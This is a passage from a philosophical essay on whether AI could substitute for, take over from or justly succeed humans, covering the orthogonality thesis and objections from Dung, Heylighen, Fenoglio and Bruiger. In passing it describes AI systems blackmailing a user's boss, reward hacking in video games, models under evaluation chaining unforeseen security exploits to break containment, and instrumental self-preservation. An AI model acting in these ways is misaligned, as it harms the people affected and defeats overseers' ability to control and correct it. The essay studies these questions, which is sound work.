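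Nothing seems to be wrong with that person's intelligence, which supports Häggström's view. The example of the general supports it too, since she constantly changes her plans to win the war but never has to ask whether her side deserves to win. Considering more means to an end is different from questioning the end, so a machine could be clever enough to escape our control and still have a terrible goal. The argument for existential risk is therefore valid if both premises are about instrumental intelligence.

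Häggström's reply is less convincing as an account of every possible superintelligence, because it assumes a fixed final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a brilliant machine couldn't realise that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine which changed its mind for this reason never had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. If we accepted this answer, no example of a mind that reasoned its way to a new goal could count against the theory, and Häggström admits that the answer has "a bit of circularity to it".

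People seem to change what they care about through reflection. Häggström attributes this to confusion about what we want, and says that one of the closest human equivalents to a paperclip maximiser is an addict who robs his mother to buy heroin. But if humans can be generally intelligent without a fixed final goal, some machines might be too.

But the orthogonality thesis requires only that some superintelligent agents could keep bad goals. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues that such agents are physically possible. One commenter offered a version of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, as an example, but another replied that AIXI can't reason about its goals.

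Even an AI built to maximise paperclips would sometimes change its goal. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the goal of ecosystem preservation, and promises to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximiser agrees because this will result in more paperclips. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) treat such cases as counterexamples to a strong version of the thesis, which holds that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in any environment. The cases don't refute a weaker version, which holds that each combination of goal and intelligence level is possible in some environment.

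### Would it have to be good?

Häggström says most of his reasoning would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would then act on. He calls this combination of claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds.

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in the foundations of ethics, 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths. Only 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral internalism, the view that sincere moral judgements motivate the person who makes them, so at most 41 per cent favoured both views.

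Dung argues that a superintelligence could be dangerous even if internalism is true, because internalism is a view about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. A professor could write excellent papers on ethics and feel no inclination to do what they recommend. Internalists accept that she could exist, but say that she doesn't fully mean her moral words. Similarly, a machine might say that killing is wrong and then kill us all to make paperclips. Internalism would imply only that the machine hadn't made a genuine moral judgement, which, as Dung says, "is not comforting".

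Dung thinks that a successful objection to the orthogonality thesis would have to show that a system can't acquire certain abilities without having certain goals. In his view, reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, suggests the opposite. Developers choose what to reward, and the system gets better at it, however silly it is. For example, some programs have learned to collect points in a video game by circling endlessly. Dung leaves open whether developers could also produce broad, real-world abilities by rewarding almost anything.

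### Do values come with intelligence?

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, published in August 2026, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen offered an objection of the kind Dung had asked for. He argues that real intelligence depends on values because no agent can consider everything that might matter. The possibilities outside chess have no limit, and even a chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could go in 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, different ways, more than the number of particles in the universe.

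Animals cope because their values direct their attention. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry, and the crack of a twig makes it stop and listen. Heylighen thinks language models cope because they absorb our values along with our knowledge from human writing. If somebody asks a model to maximise paperclip production, it will look for plausible factory designs. He puts the probability that it will suggest human flesh as a raw material at zero. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have to list every possible obstacle, from termites to sunspots, and would never finish.

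Heylighen is right that an intelligent agent needs some way to pick out what is relevant, but it doesn't need good values for that. A burglar notices locks, alarms and dark windows because he wants to steal. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned which chess positions deserved attention by playing against itself, with winning as its only goal, and it never had to examine 10^88 games. Whether a single goal could direct attention as well in the wider world is uncertain, but Heylighen's calculation doesn't rule it out.

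Heylighen also gives an example that counts against his claim about language models. He says a model trying to save a user's job might look for damaging information about the user's boss and resort to blackmail, unless its developers had trained it not to. If so, the values a model absorbs from human writing don't reliably keep it from using bad means.

His argument is better evidence about which machines people are likely to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes some writers for arguing only that a hostile superintelligence is possible and then treating it as probable. Machines that learn from human writing may well start out closer to our values than a random point on Bostrom's graph. That would reduce the danger but wouldn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about what is possible.

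### What the first charge rules out

Müller and Cannon's charge leaves substitution untouched, since a machine can do a job well without being able to reflect on its purpose.

The argument doesn't rule out takeover either. Müller and Cannon accept that very capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly, though they wouldn't call it a superintelligence. A machine that can reflect might also do so too late. The commenter who imagined the simulation describes an AI that destroys all life, spends 30 million years proving theorems about Go, and only then wonders whether Go matters.

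Justified succession is more vulnerable, because people who say that machines should inherit the world since they are more intelligent may be making the same switch of meaning. Chess ratings and benchmark scores measure how well a machine achieves goals that somebody has set. A paperclip maximiser could be superintelligent in this sense, and hardly anybody thinks it deserves our place. If "intelligent" means wise about which goals to have, superior intelligence would better support a claim to replace us, but high chess ratings and benchmark scores don't establish that a machine has that wisdom.

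Even a wise machine might conclude that humans should not survive. Müller and Cannon say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligent being might accept them, though they don't advocate the view themselves. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion, in his 2014 book, of what would follow if pleasure were the only thing of value. In that case, a superintelligence that acted on what is valuable would convert matter, including us, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which humans would keep the Milky Way and give up the other hundred billion galaxies.

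### Fenoglio's category mistake

Müller and Cannon never deny that a machine could be intelligent, but the computer scientist Enzo Fenoglio (2026) comes close to denying that one could have the kind of intelligence people have. In *Asymmetric Communication*, he argues that talk of machines replacing human intelligence rests on what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called a category mistake. In Ryle's best-known example, a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is, as if it were one more building. Fenoglio thinks people make a similar mistake when they treat intelligence as a quantity that a brain contains and a computer might contain more of. He ties intelligence to understanding, judgement and responsibility, which he regards as a matter of one's standing among other people.

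Part of his case comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that words get their meaning from how people use them with one another. Wittgenstein imagined someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain private sensation. If nobody, including the writer, can check whether he has used "S" correctly, there is no difference between using it correctly and only seeming to, so "S" has no meaning.

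Fenoglio applies the same reasoning to rules. If a pocket calculator shows 5 as the sum of 2 and 2, we call it faulty, but its circuits still obey the laws of physics. The answer is wrong by the standard of people who do arithmetic and correct one another's sums. Following a rule means taking part in a practice where others can correct you, so a machine can produce correct sums without following the rule of addition.

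Fenoglio takes his account of that practice from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who described language as a game of giving and asking for reasons. If an engineer tells a colleague that a bridge is safe, she commits herself to what follows, including that a lorry can cross it. The colleague can ask for her reasons, and if she was only guessing, she wasn't entitled to make the claim. If the bridge collapses, she will have to answer for it. Brandom uses the term "scorekeeping" for how people keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements.

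Fenoglio thinks that when a language model produces the sentence "The bridge is safe", nobody has yet made a commitment. People decide whether the sentence is correct and answer for the consequences, and it has no standing until somebody adopts it. He says a more capable model would be more persuasive but would change none of this.

### The chess engine still wins

If Fenoglio is right, a chess engine doesn't really play chess, because it makes no commitments and nobody can hold it to the rules, but it will still beat you.

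Fenoglio compares AI with the car, which took over much of the horse's work without sharing its physiology. He says such technologies expanded what people could do without replacing the originals. But the number of horses in the United States fell by more than four-fifths between 1915 and 1960. Machines could put people out of work, as cars did horses, without having intelligence in Fenoglio's sense.

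He could reply that someone must still judge what the machines produce, just as an aircraft needs a pilot no matter how sophisticated it is. But one person may be able to take responsibility for the output of a thousand machines, which would leave little work for the other 999 people.

In a 2023 paper that Fenoglio cites, Luciano Floridi argues that AI systems can act successfully without being intelligent. He calls this "agency without intelligence" in the paper's title. If he is right, we cannot conclude that a machine's abilities are limited just because it isn't intelligent. Bostrom gave a similar warning in 2012, writing that systems might fail our standards of rationality or morality and still be "very powerful".

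The idea of a machine takeover raises the same problem. Fenoglio discusses an incident that OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face described in July 2026, in which models under evaluation combined security exploits that nobody had foreseen to reach a narrow goal. He argues that this was not an agent escaping control, since people had set the goal and the permissions, detected the breach, contained it and answered for it.

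That is a reasonable account of who was to blame, but Fenoglio also accepts that machines can act faster than people can supervise them. If people one day fail to contain such a breach, they will have lost control even though they are responsible for it. He calls a network of machines whose output no human reads a "signal-processing pipeline", and says it might have effects but would mean nothing. But if such a pipeline ran the power stations and kept everybody out, that would be a takeover even if its signals meant nothing.

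### Bodies with needs

Other critics connect intelligence with life. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, argues that things matter to an organism because it depends on its surroundings and will die if it doesn't maintain itself. On this view, intelligence serves the organism's needs. Because a tool has no needs, any intelligence it shows belongs to the people who made or use it. Bruiger says that even flight originates in a creature's desire to get from one place to another.

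Bruiger says that biologically, intelligence is the ability to survive, and that every living thing is therefore intelligent. This definition does not depend on humans, since an alien organism could satisfy it. But it oddly counts mould as intelligent and excludes a program that proved a new theorem. The program's makers cannot take all the credit for a proof that none of them could have found.

Heylighen argues that evolution gave animals a drive to compete for resources, whereas developers select AI for its usefulness. If the electricity fails, a language model stops and does nothing to restore the supply. He concludes that we needn't worry about AI wanting to enslave or exterminate us.

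However, an agent doesn't need a survival instinct to have a reason to keep going. Bostrom pointed out that almost any long-term goal provides one, because the agent is more likely to achieve the goal if it still exists. Müller and Cannon quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. How strongly this applies to a particular machine depends on how it pursues goals, and lacking a metabolism doesn't determine that. Bruiger thinks that a machine with a living body's needs would have "a will of its own" and might escape our control. On his view, giving machines real intelligence would make takeover more likely.

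The embodiment argument has more force against justified succession, mainly because of what it implies about feeling. Heylighen argues that to feel something is to experience it as good or bad for one's own life. A language model has no life that a prompt could help or harm, and he doubts that a robot made of hard, inert parts would be much different. If he is right, today's machines can't enjoy anything, and the arguments of Shiller and Faggella, which depend on the value of experience, don't support handing the world over to them. But Heylighen explicitly declines to restrict feeling to biological organisms, so his objection wouldn't apply to a machine that maintained itself in a sufficiently lifelike way.

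### Could machines join in?

Fenoglio's charge also has more force here than against the other two kinds of replacement. A claim to our place is an entitlement. On Brandom's account, people acquire entitlements by giving reasons that others can challenge, so no benchmark score could show that a machine had one. Anyone who argues directly from superior intelligence to a right to succeed us has left out this step. The objection doesn't apply to Shiller's argument, because he bases the machines' claim on how well their lives would go. Babies can't exchange reasons either, but their interests still count.

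The charge would beg the question if it excluded machines for ever. Fenoglio says that participation is a position and not an ability, so a machine could not become a participant through its own capabilities alone. He says no behaviour could prove that it had become one, even if it argued well, kept its promises and corrected its mistakes for a century. But he leaves open whether future institutions could give machines a position in which others could challenge and penalise them. If they did, his objection to calling those machines intelligent would no longer apply.

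This leaves the question of whom a community ought to admit. Courts in the American South once refused to let enslaved people testify against whites. The courts were wrong, partly because enslaved people could give and assess reasons perfectly well. If that ability made the exclusion unjust, then a machine's abilities are relevant to whether we should admit it. It is hard to explain what the courts got wrong without appealing to ability. Fenoglio acknowledges that communities can preserve errors as well as truths, but he doesn't offer a test for when an exclusion is an error.

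Fenoglio also insists that the practice be human. When groups of language models develop conventions among themselves, he says these count as norms only if people eventually take them up. But nobody outside our species had to approve our norms before they counted. He quotes Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him, but talking lions might still understand one another. Brandom's game, as Fenoglio describes it, requires players who can challenge one another, justify themselves and suffer penalties. If a group of machines did all this among themselves, Fenoglio would need a further reason to deny that they were playing.
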